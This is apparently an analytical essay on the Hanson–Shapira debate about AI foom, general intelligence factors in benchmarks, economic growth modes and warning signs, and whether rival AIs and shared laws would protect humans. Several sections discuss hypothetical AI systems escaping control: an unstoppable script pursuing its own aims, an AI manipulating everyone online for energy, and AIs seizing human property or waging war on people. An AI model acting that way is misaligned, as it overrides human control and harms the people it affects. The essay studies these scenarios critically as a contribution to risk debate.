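Shapira tried to single out intelligence by comparing it with transport. He said that when people build machines to do something animals do, such as moving quickly with a heavy load, the machines tend to surpass nature soon and by a wide margin. He thought optimization power could rise in the same way within about a year. Hanson replied that making transport twice as good doesn't make the economy twice as good or make transport much easier to improve further. Shapira said his argument didn't require self-improvement, since evolution could have doubled the brain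 without it. Hanson said he still didn't see how this led to foom.

By this point, Hanson and Shapira were arguing about different claims. Shapira's fear of agents that nobody can stop would be justified even if a machine reached a very high level of intelligence through ordinary engineering, with no self-improvement. But that wouldn't show that *one* machine would get there long before the rest.

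When Shapira described optimization power as the quality of the plan a system finds for any goal, Hanson asked, "Why isn't that just a summary of our overall capacities?" Shapira answered that it can naturally be considered separately, as the speed of transport can. But you can measure a train's speed without knowing about the rest of the economy, while how well someone can reach arbitrary goals depends on what they know, what they own and who will help them.

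### The betterness explosion

Hanson had been making this complaint for years. In 2011 he wrote *The Betterness Explosion*, a short satire that tells the foom story with "betterness" in place of "intelligence". Hanania enjoyed it so much that he read it aloud on his podcast. In the satire, someone discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work ethic. He also uses it to improve the theory, which makes him better still. Soon he can win elections or conquer anybody who opposes him, so it is very important that the first person to discover the theory be nice.

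Hanson explained the joke by distinguishing abstractions that describe a feature of the world you can adjust directly, as if with a knob, from those that only summarise how things look to us. We can talk about a nicer world, for example, but no knob makes the world nicer. Intelligence, in the plain sense of being able to do many mental tasks, seemed to him close to a general measure of capacity, like a country's wealth. Rich countries can do more of almost everything, but nobody thinks a country can become rich just by deciding to.

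Hanania raised the common objection that an AI would think a million times faster than a person. Hanson answered that Walmart doesn't grow 100,000 times faster for having 100,000 employees. He said that doubling the number of researchers, or the speed at which they think, wouldn't necessarily double economic growth, because innovators also have to try things out in the world, which is slow, and get ideas from elsewhere.

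He also borrowed an idea from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who arranged knowledge in a hierarchy from very general to very specific. Running a coal plant takes some thermodynamics, but also knowing where the pipes come in and what schedules the staff keep. A general discovery is worth more than a specific one because it applies in more places, but most useful knowledge is specific. A deep insight into intelligence itself would sit near the top, where discoveries are rare, and a machine would still have to collect many specific facts.

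The satire works because better hair and better investments have little in common except that we like them. One reader of the essay objected that intelligence might be different, since a real mechanism could underlie many kinds of mental work, and improving it would improve them all. Another argued that nobody would need a theory, because with a working mind in software you could add neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep whatever helped. The satire can't rule out either possibility, because it only shows that having a word for being good at everything doesn't guarantee that the ability has an underlying cause.

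Hanson made a concession when he told Hanania that "intelligence" does have a meaning for individual people, because those who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. He mentioned several possible causes, including faster brains and bigger ones. Speed and size are hard to change in a person but among the easiest things to change in a computer. If either turned out to be the cause, increasing it could make a machine more intelligent in general, though the gain might not be as large as Shapira expects.

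### Three arguments Hanson didn't get to answer

Shapira makes three further arguments against the culture account in his written commentary. He didn't raise them in the debate, so the replies here are inferred from Hanson's stated views.

One example is Einstein, who produced special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. Shapira calls his brain a "one-man optimization accumulator" and thinks it strange to credit culture with the work. Einstein did have help. Hendrik Lorentz had already published the central equations of special relativity, which are named after him, and general relativity uses a geometry that nineteenth-century mathematicians had worked out. Einstein still made the decisive step himself. Hanson can accept that, because invention is half of what he means by innovation. The example weakens his position only if one mind could make many such steps in quick succession,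 with no new experiments and nobody else's work to build on.

AlphaZero is a harder case for Hanson. Shapira suggests that in 1970 someone with Hanson's views might have said that people play chess well because they write books of moves and learn from each other's games. DeepMind's program started with only the rules, trained itself, and quickly reached human level. So at least one skill that people had built up through culture could be learned without it. But sixteen months before the debate, Hanson had told Hanania that AI does best at games because the rules let a program generate its own data. Most of the world has no such rules. And the language models that revived the dispute learned from an enormous archive of human writing, which is about as close to absorbing culture as a machine can come.

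The argument from instant diffusion uses Hanson's own model, in which diffusion usually limits growth, against him. A single AI with more computing power than all of humanity and better algorithms could pass a discovery from one part of itself to another in under a millisecond. Diffusion time would fall to nearly zero, so Hanson's model should predict explosive growth.

Hanson would need a good answer to this argument, but it has two limits. First, he counts putting an idea to use as part of diffusion, and getting the plans sooner doesn't make a factory any faster to rebuild. Second, the argument starts with a machine that already outweighs humanity. Before that point there would be many AIs, and if they could copy each other's discoveries just as quickly, fast diffusion would help them all grow together.

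### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, came close to testing what apes lack. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated.

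| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | About 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | About 59% | 33–36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but got about twice as many of the social ones right, with the widest gap on copying a demonstrated solution. Hanson's account predicts this pattern. If humans simply had more of one general quantity, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. The result is also a problem for an argument from brain size, because a child of that age already has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee.

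But the children were toddlers, and many of the apes were adults. An adult human would far outscore any chimpanzee on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues would credit much of that later lead to what children learn from other people, but testing at a single age can't separate the effects of learning from those of brain development. The experimenters were also human, so the apes had to read and copy a member of another species. And the study didn't test invention, where Shapira thinks general intelligence shows.

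### Do AI systems share a general factor?

Psychologists have argued about whether intelligence is one thing since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this finding, estimates how much of the variation among test-takers a single underlying number could explain. According to Krakauer, that share is typically 40–60% for people. Several researchers have now asked the same question about AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) as the tests.

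Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used July 2026 scores from the website Artificial Analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) draws on the same website, so its similar result is only partly independent. Krakauer collected a much smaller set of scores himself, mostly from developers' reports. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative work in six domains, including storytelling.

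| Study | Systems | Tests | Variation on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of what the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of the total |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of the total |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% of the total |

Scores move together partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, though his sample was too small to be sure that it fell at all. Krakauer's fell from 90% to 77%, and a strong common factor remains in both analyses.

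It also reaches beyond exam questions. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, hid each in turn, and tried to predict it from the other eleven. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a more detailed profile for 81%. (The eleven included the other three work benchmarks, which makes the prediction easier.)

Some signs also point to more than one dimension. *AGC-Bench* still finds the creativity factor after removing the effect of a reasoning test, although that was a single test of letter puzzles and could easily miss much of general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which accounted for only a third of the shared variation, though the factors were correlated with each other.

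Krakauer goes further, arguing that the general factor hides trade-offs because most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes it. Those negative correlations are mostly a result of arithmetic, since his general factor is close to a plain average of five scores, and what is left after subtracting an average must sum to roughly zero. Five such remainders would have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs, and his figure is −0.24. He also reports that the factor weakened from 92% to 77% between two generations of models, but he had only seven models in each.

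All this makes it hard to maintain that "intelligence" is an empty word for AI. But it doesn't refute Hanson, because his account also predicts a general factor. If you scored countries on their roads, hospitals, universities and armies, you would find a strong general factor, and you would call it wealth. Models from well-funded developers could do well on everything for a similar reason. Krakauer adds that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers aim at known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together without a single ability causing it. He distinguishes a general factor that summarises scores from one that *causes* them, and only the second would be something developers could increase to raise all the scores.

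In this research, model size comes closest to a single control over intelligence. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found a general factor alongside a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose with model size very consistently across different kinds of model and contributor, with a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The link between size and ordinary benchmark scores had a reliability of only 0.53, and gains from size on one benchmark sometimes went with losses on another. Many of the models were variants of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than the number of models suggests.

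That is better evidence for Shapira than anything he could infer from the human pelvis, but it doesn't fully support his claim. Factor scores only measure models relative to one another, so they can't show that one system is ten times as intelligent as another, and a benchmark with a maximum score of 100% can't measure ability beyond that level. A larger model also costs more to train, and a rival with the same money can train one too. One machine would pull far ahead of the others only if its owners had much more money to spend or a method that nobody else could copy.

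## Would economic data give warning in time?

Shapira's second crux was whether economic statistics would show that AI was about to transform the world early enough for people to react. Hanson thinks they would, while Shapira thinks it would be too late by the time the statistics moved. Hanson's confidence comes from a theory of economic history he has held since the 1990s, which predicts much wilder change than you might expect from a sceptic.

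### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that the estimates were fitted well by three *growth modes*, which are long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, with short transitions between them. He presented the figures to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

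| Mode | Began | Doubling time | Doublings by 2008, on Hanson's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | Within the past few centuries | 15 years | 10 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next jump is of similar size, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which is faster than his own ratios imply. In his commentary on the 2024 debate, Shapira described Hanson's main scenario as the economy doubling every two months. At that rate, it would double six times in a year and become 64 times as large. At today's pace, the same growth would take 90 years.

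Hanson doesn't expect slow change forever, though he has never been very sure of the numbers. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short mailing-list message, he put the next doubling time anywhere from one month to four years. The paper says its pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He has just two transitions between human economies to generalise from. He sometimes adds the growth of animal brains, which doubled about every 30 million years, and of genomes before that, but admits these older cases are speculative.

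The data are also poor. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* notes that Hanson relied mainly on the economic historian Brad DeLong's numbers, and raises the question of how anyone knows what the world produced in 5000 BCE. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history might show continuous acceleration instead of separate growth modes. The difference matters for warning because, in Hanson's version, growth is steady right up to the break. An ordinary year of growth is therefore no evidence that the break is far away, and any warning has to come from the transition itself.

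### What would set it off

Hanson suggests that the next transition could come from machines that can do people's jobs. Factories can already double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks or months, according to the Overcoming Bias post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. But new machines are of little use without people to work with them, and raising a person takes decades. If factories could make substitutes for nearly all workers, this limit would disappear.

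Economists call the result an AK model. Output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital, which now includes the artificial workers, and *A* is the annual output per unit of capital. If owners reinvest a fraction *s* of the output, capital grows at a rate of *sA*, and it keeps growing at that rate because extra machines no longer run short of workers. For capital to double every two months, reinvested output would have to be about four times the value of the capital per year. Hanson thinks factories are already that productive when they have enough workers.

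The same post dismisses the intelligence explosion as one of thousands of feedback loops people could imagine. Denser cities produce more innovation, for instance, and some of that innovation makes cities denser. Only about five loops in history have changed the basic growth rate, so being able to imagine another is weak evidence that it would change the rate too.

In the 2008 article, Hanson pictured human jobs as land and machine ability as a rising sea. He wrote that the sea had risen gradually so far, with machines displacing fairly few workers and in most cases greatly raising the incomes of others. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the wages of machinists and designers. A small further rise, however, would flood a wide plateau just above the waterline all at once. He expected such a plateau if the machines were copies of human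 brains, because they would be about as good as people at most things.

If this picture is right, job statistics are a poor early warning. The share of jobs lost so far depends on how many jobs were easy to automate, and it is a poor measure of how close machines are to being able to do many of the rest. Building the machines and putting them to work would still take time, but most of the warning might come after machines had become nearly as capable as people.

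### How long would people have?

Hanson told Shapira that the acceleration wouldn't happen over a weekend and suggested it would take about five years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 statement in which he put it at roughly a decade.

Hanson gets these figures by scaling down earlier transitions. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, or about a third of farming's doubling time, and a third of 15 years is five years. The shift to farming took a few millennia, or only about 1% of a 250,000-year doubling time, and 1% of 15 years is about two months. The scaling is crude, but five years comes from only one of the two precedents, and the other would leave almost no time. In 2008, he said that a transition as rapid as the agricultural one would be more sudden.

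Hanson's 2000 paper gives a reason to worry about the farming precedent in particular. In it, he estimates how far each new mode replaced the old one and how far the two worked alongside each other. Farming mostly replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the industrial transition smoother. Machines that do people's jobs are substitutes for workers, almost by definition. If substitution is what matters, the next transition should look more like the abrupt one to farming.

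Hanson also argued in the debate that the world mostly grows together. It is hard for a small part to grow much faster than the rest, because growth comes mainly from trading and sharing ideas with everybody else. This describes the last couple of centuries fairly well, but not the start of farming. By his own account, a few of the world's four million people settled down then, and their communities soon made up most of the world's population. Overcoming Bias' *Flexible Law Wins* also acknowledges that earlier transitions gave an advantage to the places that went first.

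Shapira objected afterwards that "the world" here means the human world. Apes haven't shared in human growth, and horses stopped sharing in it when people no longer needed them for transport. Still, early farming spread over thousands of years through many separate communities. It is evidence that growth can be very uneven, but that is far less extreme than one machine outgrowing everyone else.

### A century away, or overdue?

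Hanson cares most about the percentage of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. When Shapira asked whether people might still be better than AIs at some jobs in 2100, Hanson said that was "not at all crazy". Shapira summarised Hanson's view by saying that human-level AI could be a hundred years away. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson had said it was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

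His reasons in 2019 were mostly about the field's record. He counted several earlier booms, each with demonstrations that impressed people as much as AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) just had. He also thought progress came in many small steps, so if decades of work had brought researchers only halfway, they were very unlikely to cover the rest in the next five years. He distrusted surveys in which AI researchers gave dates 40 or 50 years away, because the same researchers gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs.

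Hanson was taking what forecasters call the *outside view*, predicting from the record of similar past cases. His opponents mostly take the *inside view*, predicting from a model of how this particular case works. He thinks people who do that are too easily impressed by their own models.

But an outside view has to extrapolate from some past record, and Hanson uses two that give very different dates. His job measure gives a very distant one. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a speaker said that the fraction of the economy AI has automated is tiny, so extrapolating it as Hanson likes to do gives "centuries or something". His record of growth modes gives a much closer date. By 2008 the industrial mode had already doubled more times than the hunting or farming modes ever did, and Hanson wrote that another transition seemed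 overdue. Comparing the industrial mode with the 16 doublings of animal brains gave him a date of around 2075. Choosing between the two records requires some idea of how AI works.

### Would the method have foreseen humans?

In his best challenge, Shapira asked what way of reasoning would have let a Robin Hanson living at the dawn of humanity predict the power people have now.

Hanson answered that he would have looked at culture. An observer could have seen that early humans passed innovations to one another faster than other animals did, and could have predicted that culture would improve itself and growth would accelerate. The sudden steps would have been harder to foresee. Shapira then played a sceptic who had read the literature on natural selection and wanted evidence that culture would let one species move into every niche. Hanson offered none, and readily admitted that much about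 the future of AI is hard to predict.

Shapira took this as an admission that the method would miss the kind of event he fears. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to explain why uncertainty "translates into a 50% chance of us all dying in the next generation".

Hanson's imaginary observer notices early humans only because he already knows to watch culture, which is an inside view. Hanson more or less conceded this a little later, when he said that early humans doubled only every quarter of a million years, so someone tracking all mammals or whole continents might have missed them. His solution for AI is to track the outcome he cares about, the loss of most jobs, which makes him less likely to watch the wrong thing.

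Shapira didn't explain why uncertainty should lead to an estimate of 50%. A method that fails to predict one huge event in millions of years isn't obviously bad, since one that did predict it might also have predicted many upheavals that never came. He was still facing the question in 2026, when Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcast host, told him there were no comparable past events to provide a base rate for doom. Shapira replied that you could say that about anything. That may be a fair defence of guessing without a base rate, but it gives no reason to choose 50% over 5%.

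### The tigers

In the debate, Shapira compared AI to humans, who spread out of their niche faster than other species could evolve a response. He later developed this into an extended analogy about tigers in his commentary.

Shapira compares our position now to that of the Tasmanian tiger, a marsupial that people drove extinct in 1936. If the tigers had seen the human economy speed up in the late 1700s, they would have had a few decades to react, but a species adapts through its genes, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. He estimates that their reaction would have been about a thousand times too slow, and that they would have needed to act when humans were still telling stories around campfires. He thinks the equivalent of that campfire stage for us was deep learning in the 2010s, or even the first electronic computers.

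Hanson partly answered this in the debate when he said that other species were very poor at monitoring threats and coordinating against them, with nobody to report crimes to a central bureau of enforcement. People can read the statistics and pass laws within a few years. For a five-year transition, that is perhaps a little too slow or just fast enough, but nowhere near a thousand times too slow. The tigers also didn't build the humans and had no way to test them or switch them off.

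The analogy works much better for the period after the transition. If the economy doubles every two months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to an economy about 4,000 times larger than the one its drafters studied, so people would have to do nearly everything important before the transition.

It also doesn't show when to act. If electronic computers were the campfires, they appeared about seventy years ago, and it's hard to say what anyone in the 1950s could usefully have done about today's AI. Hanson made this point to AI Impacts by imagining people in the year 1000 being asked to found a field of study to prevent nuclear war.

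### Has Hanson's alarm gone off?

Near the end of the debate, Shapira asked what would make Hanson worry about rapid extinction. Hanson said he would watch for machines taking over job tasks at a substantially faster rate, along with a matching rise in revenue for the companies that supply the automation and for the infrastructure they pay for. If he saw a departure from trend, he would look more closely at the areas where it was happening. He wouldn't call for a halt, because he thinks people will mostly have to wait for concrete systems and test those.

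Revenue has departed from trend. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. At that rate, it doubled every seven or eight months. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures are unaudited and come from the companies themselves or from leaks. They are also calculated by scaling up revenue from a short recent period to a full year.

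The infrastructure figures are firmer. Nvidia, which makes most of the AI chips, took in $96.2 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, more than double its revenue a year earlier, Fortune reported from the company's results. But AI companies and their backers buy many of those chips with money they hope to earn back later, so the sales partly reflect hopes for future automation.

Despite this growth, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of only a little over $100 billion by August. That equals about a third of 1% of the US economy, and many of their customers are outside the US. Eight more doublings would bring their revenue close to the size of the whole US economy, which would take about five years at OpenAI's recent pace. It would be silly to predict this, but it shows how quickly revenue that Hanson could dismiss might become too large for anyone to dismiss.

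Adoption is moving more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to a Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. McKinsey's figures are self-reported by companies in a survey.

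Employment has hardly changed. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in 2026 that AI had not yet had a detectable negative effect on the American job market, which was about as strong as it had ever been. He also doubted the popular claim that AI was taking new graduates' jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) agrees with him about the market as a whole, but finds employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations 19% below that of their peers. So Hanson's revenue sign has appeared, but his jobs sign has appeared at most for one small group, and economists still dispute that case.

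### Longer and longer tasks

Shapira and people who share his views would watch what the systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Estimates of the recent doubling time for task length range from three months to a little over four.

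METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that this may only reduce the length of the tasks models can handle by a constant factor, without changing the growth rate. If models can handle real tasks only a tenth as long as their test scores imply, with a doubling every four months they would reach the implied length in about 13 months. The post also warns that the trend has relied on rapidly growing inputs. For example, the computing power used for training has been doubling about every six months, and each further doubling is harder to pay for.

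Hanson's stronger objection is that ability can grow enormously without doing much to the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Chad Jones, who observes that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones explains this with "weak links". A process with many necessary steps can go only as well as its worst step, as when the failure of one seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. This already seems to be happening in software. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

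The wide gap between the two kinds of measure supports Hanson's forecast that AI will take a long time to replace most workers. But it also weakens his case for using job statistics as an alarm, because if jobs lag years behind ability, those statistics reflect what machines could do years earlier.

Whether that lag is dangerous depends on which jobs an AI would have to master first. To take over most of the economy, AI would have to fix thousands of weak links, but a foom would need only AI research to speed up, and the companies that do it employ too few people to show in national statistics. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even so, Hanson conceded that a coarse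 measure of early mammals would have missed this kind of local change. He could meet the objection by tracking automation inside AI companies separately, and his promise to look closely wherever things depart from trend seems to require that.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson returned to the subject around spring 2025 in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on Overcoming Bias. "GPT" here means "general purpose technology", such as steam, electricity or the personal computer. He wrote that these took decades to have a wide impact because firms had to reorganise their work and build other things to go with them. He compared the excitement about AI to the dot-com boom, when people dismissed economists who said the old rules still applied.

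Readers pushed back in the comments, and someone, apparently Hanson, replied. One reader felt that AI was improving at least five times faster than the internet had in the 1990s. He replied that the rate at which AI is used to change big parts of the economy is more relevant than personal experience of the technology. Another reader suggested that AI could do much of the reorganising itself, which would remove the main reason for delay. He replied that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task" and wouldn't be any time soon. He also doubted that innovation as a whole had sped up, because economic growth was no higher than before, so by that standard there was no warning in 2025.

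When somebody proposed a wager on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, Hanson said he'd bet that neither would go far outside the usual range. In 2026 he told Goldfine he thought human extinction was unlikely. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on that year's revenue figures.

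## Would competing AIs and shared laws protect people?

Hanson thinks people would have some protection even if economic statistics gave them no useful warning. Although he doesn't expect AIs to be fond of people, he expects them to need laws for dealing with one another, and he thinks the same laws could cover people.

### The argument

Hanson set this out most fully on Bankless. Putting aside the story of one system that outgrows everything else, he asked the hosts to imagine a whole world of AIs that keep improving while their values drift apart. He called this the more likely default. His case that people could live safely in that world has four premises:

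1. Many AIs will exist at similar levels of ability.
2. They will have conflicts with one another.
3. They will need law and property rights to keep those conflicts peaceful.
4. If they robbed or killed people, they would weaken the rules that protect them from each other.

Hanson said the world already contains billions of people and millions of firms and government agencies, and they find it hard to coordinate. He expected the same of AIs. He also cited his friend Eric Drexler, who has argued that most systems in an advanced AI economy could have narrow jobs, as most firms do. If one AI started to misbehave while it was still ordinary, its owners could bring in thousands of others to help stop it.

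Hanson relied on the same idea in 2024. Shapira imagined a future model, "GPT-10", giving a business owner a money-making script. When the owner runs it, the script pursues its own aims, and nobody can stop it. Hanson compared the model to a consultant who sometimes gives bad advice, and said everyone else would have AIs protecting them. Shapira added that such a system might manipulate everybody on the internet at once to get the energy it wanted. Hanson replied that this might follow if there were only one such system, but not if there were billions at similar levels.

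Hanson said on Bankless that the main danger in Yudkowsky's scenario is that the AI has no equals, and that its strange goals matter less. Such an AI can take whatever it likes, but if it had many equals, it would have to worry about offending them, even with the same goals. If he is right, making sure that no single AI dominates is more urgent than giving AIs human values.

### Why nobody robs the retirees

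In Hanson's default future, machines do nearly all the work and people live on their savings. The AIs could ignore these people or take their money. Hanson compared this with how we treat retired people now. Workers could kill all the retirees and take their savings, which he said "would actually physically work". He argued that they don't because the same institutions protect everybody, so after the killings each worker would have to wonder who was next.

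Hanson's argument doesn't depend on the retirees being strong, so it is meant to hold however far the AIs surpass us, as long as they still have to fear each other.

The risk needed to deter AIs from taking people's property depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share *h* of the world's wealth and the AIs own the rest. If the AIs leave people alone, they keep 1 − *h*. If they try to seize the people's share, there is a probability *p* that the whole system of property collapses and they lose everything. Otherwise they get everything, so on average they end up with 1 − *p*. They therefore gain from attacking only if *p* is smaller than *h*. When people own 1% of everything, a 2% risk of collapse is enough to deter the AIs, but when people own half, the risk has to be above 50%.

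Hanson gave no such numbers, and real AIs might be less cautious than this or much more so. But the example suggests that people would be safest once they owned very little compared with the AIs. They would be most at risk earlier, when they still owned most things and the AIs had just become strong enough to take them.

It's also hard to say how large *p* would be. Retirees vote, they are other people's parents, and nearly every worker hopes to retire someday. A worker who robs them sets a precedent that could ruin him in thirty years. AIs will never become human, so they could agree to protect all property except what humans own, without much reason to fear that rule themselves. People have kept up similar rules for generations. The United States protected its citizens' property in the same decades in which it took land from Native Americans, and its courts enforced contracts for the sale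 of slaves.

### The horses

Hanson didn't claim that economics guarantees anyone's safety. He listed murder, war and revolution as the usual ways people get killed, and added displacement, in which something outcompetes people and leaves them nowhere to live. He said people could suffer the way horses did when cars arrived.

A host doubted that any particular horse had suffered, since life on an equestrian farm sounded better than pulling a buggy. Hanson said the harm was the drop in their numbers, but he believed there were now as many horses as there had ever been. This is wrong at least for the United States, which had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only a few million by 1960, and still has less than half the peak number.

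Competition among car makers didn't help horses, because the makers were competing for the riders' money. People in Hanson's future would be in a better position than the horses were, because they can own shares, land and savings. But this only helps those who have savings, and when he made this argument, Hanson didn't say what would happen to everyone else. Even if nobody broke a law, some people would call the result doom, though Hanson wouldn't.

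### Humans against robots

When one of the hosts asked Hanson to compare the chances of a single superintelligent AI killing everyone and a war between humans and robots, he said the war seemed "far more likely". He gives the lone takeover only about a 1% chance, so the war could still be unlikely. He didn't estimate the chance of a war, which people could lose.

Hanson expected the division between humans and robots to compete with many others. People already form coalitions by age, sex, wealth, ethnicity and profession, and within a firm, engineers may side against marketers. A future conflict might set humans and AIs who are good with words against humans and AIs who are good with shapes. He said coalitions are unstable because somebody can always propose a new one that splits the old one.

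The host thought people would find it unusually easy to treat robots as an enemy, because robots would look different and use up resources, and people have a history of turning on outsiders. Hanson later observed that AI had frightened people most when language models made it most like them, and he took this as a sign that very advanced AIs might seem quite human. Our descendants may also add machine parts to themselves, which would make them harder to distinguish from robots.

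That reasonably answers the worry that people would start the fight, but it is less reassuring about the AIs. Shifting coalitions protect a weak group only while others gain from having it as an ally, and AIs may gain little from allies who think slowly and bring nothing except their savings. An alliance against people would also only have to hold together until it won.

### Corporations and competition

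In the debate with Shapira, Hanson argued that people already live among superintelligences, in his loose sense of the word. A corporation is far better than any of its customers at designing a product or a commercial, and corporations try to trick people into bad purchases and bad jobs. People get by because they can take their money or labour to a competitor. Elections restrain governments in a similar way, he said, because voters can choose someone else.

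Shapira agreed that this works for corporations, partly because a company knows everyone else would push back if it wrecked the world to make another dollar. He expected some AIs to know that people would love to push back but no longer could. Hanson asked why such AIs would exist in the future when nothing like them exists now. Shapira said they would have more optimization power, like a band of modern humans arriving among an ancient tribe. Hanson answered that corporations already have vastly more of it than individual people do, and the two got no further on this point.

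Shapira gave a better reply in his commentary, which Hanson had no opportunity to answer. Corporations are only mildly superintelligent, he wrote, because they rely on human brains, and one that tried to overthrow a government would not have enough of them. He worries about something that can copy itself a billion times, with each copy much better than the best human at everything.

Human employees also restrain a corporation. A company that planned something monstrous would need many of them to go along with it, and any of them could refuse or leak the plan. If AIs replaced these employees, that protection would disappear unless the AIs were also willing to refuse.

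Hanson's comparison still has some force, because customers today don't have to match the companies that sell to them, as long as other companies do. If several AIs stayed close in ability, their rivalry might protect people in the same way. But companies compete for customers because they can't simply take customers' money, so the argument from competition depends on the AIs respecting property.

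### Judging a country by its crime rate

Hanson told Shapira that people could judge whether a society of AIs would respect the law in the same way they judge whether a foreign country is safe to visit. We check how often people there break the law, he said, and whether the law would punish someone who hurt us or let us sue for damages. We don't poll the inhabitants to see how closely their values match ours.

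Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson said that you might have to look out for sudden changes in law, and that someone retiring abroad needs a longer forecast than someone visiting for a week. Even in 1935, he said, a week's trip to Germany might have been okay. Shapira granted the point about short trips. But Hanson's own comparison is with retirement, and people couldn't go home from a world run by AIs.

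In his commentary, Shapira explained that Poland stood for the whole world, with no other country to escape to. A stronger group can cut a weaker one out of its courts and its economy whenever it chooses. Hanson answered the example directly only in his remark about sudden changes in law, which describes the problem but offers little solution.

The Nazi government took much of German Jews' property through laws and decrees, so the crime-rate test would also have missed most of that theft. Hanson did say that people should look at what the laws are as well as how often people break them, but Germany's laws in 1930 gave little hint of what they would be in 1938.

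### Shared systems

Shapira then asked whether Hanson really expected AIs to accept people's money and respect their property. Hanson replied mostly with advice. He thought one of the biggest risks was that people would see AIs as a separate category and create separate legal, financial and political systems for them. The AIs would then have fewer ties to people and, once they were stronger, fewer qualms about disrupting them. He wanted humans and AIs to share systems of government, finance, employment and relationships. He said that mixing groups like this has been the best general strategy in human history for limiting harm between them.

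German history partly supports Hanson. Jews had been full citizens of Germany since 1871 and shared its courts, banks and army. The Nazi government pushed them out of those institutions before it began murdering them on a large scale, which fits his belief that separation is dangerous. But sharing the institutions didn't prevent the separation, because the stronger side could exclude the weaker one.

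Shapira decided afterwards that bringing up the rule of law had been pointless, because the real disagreement was about whether AIs would ever be vastly more intelligent than people. That seems too quick, because Hanson also expects our descendants to be vastly more capable than we are. The future he expects therefore also has an enormous gap between people and the AIs as a group, and he claims that law could protect people despite it.

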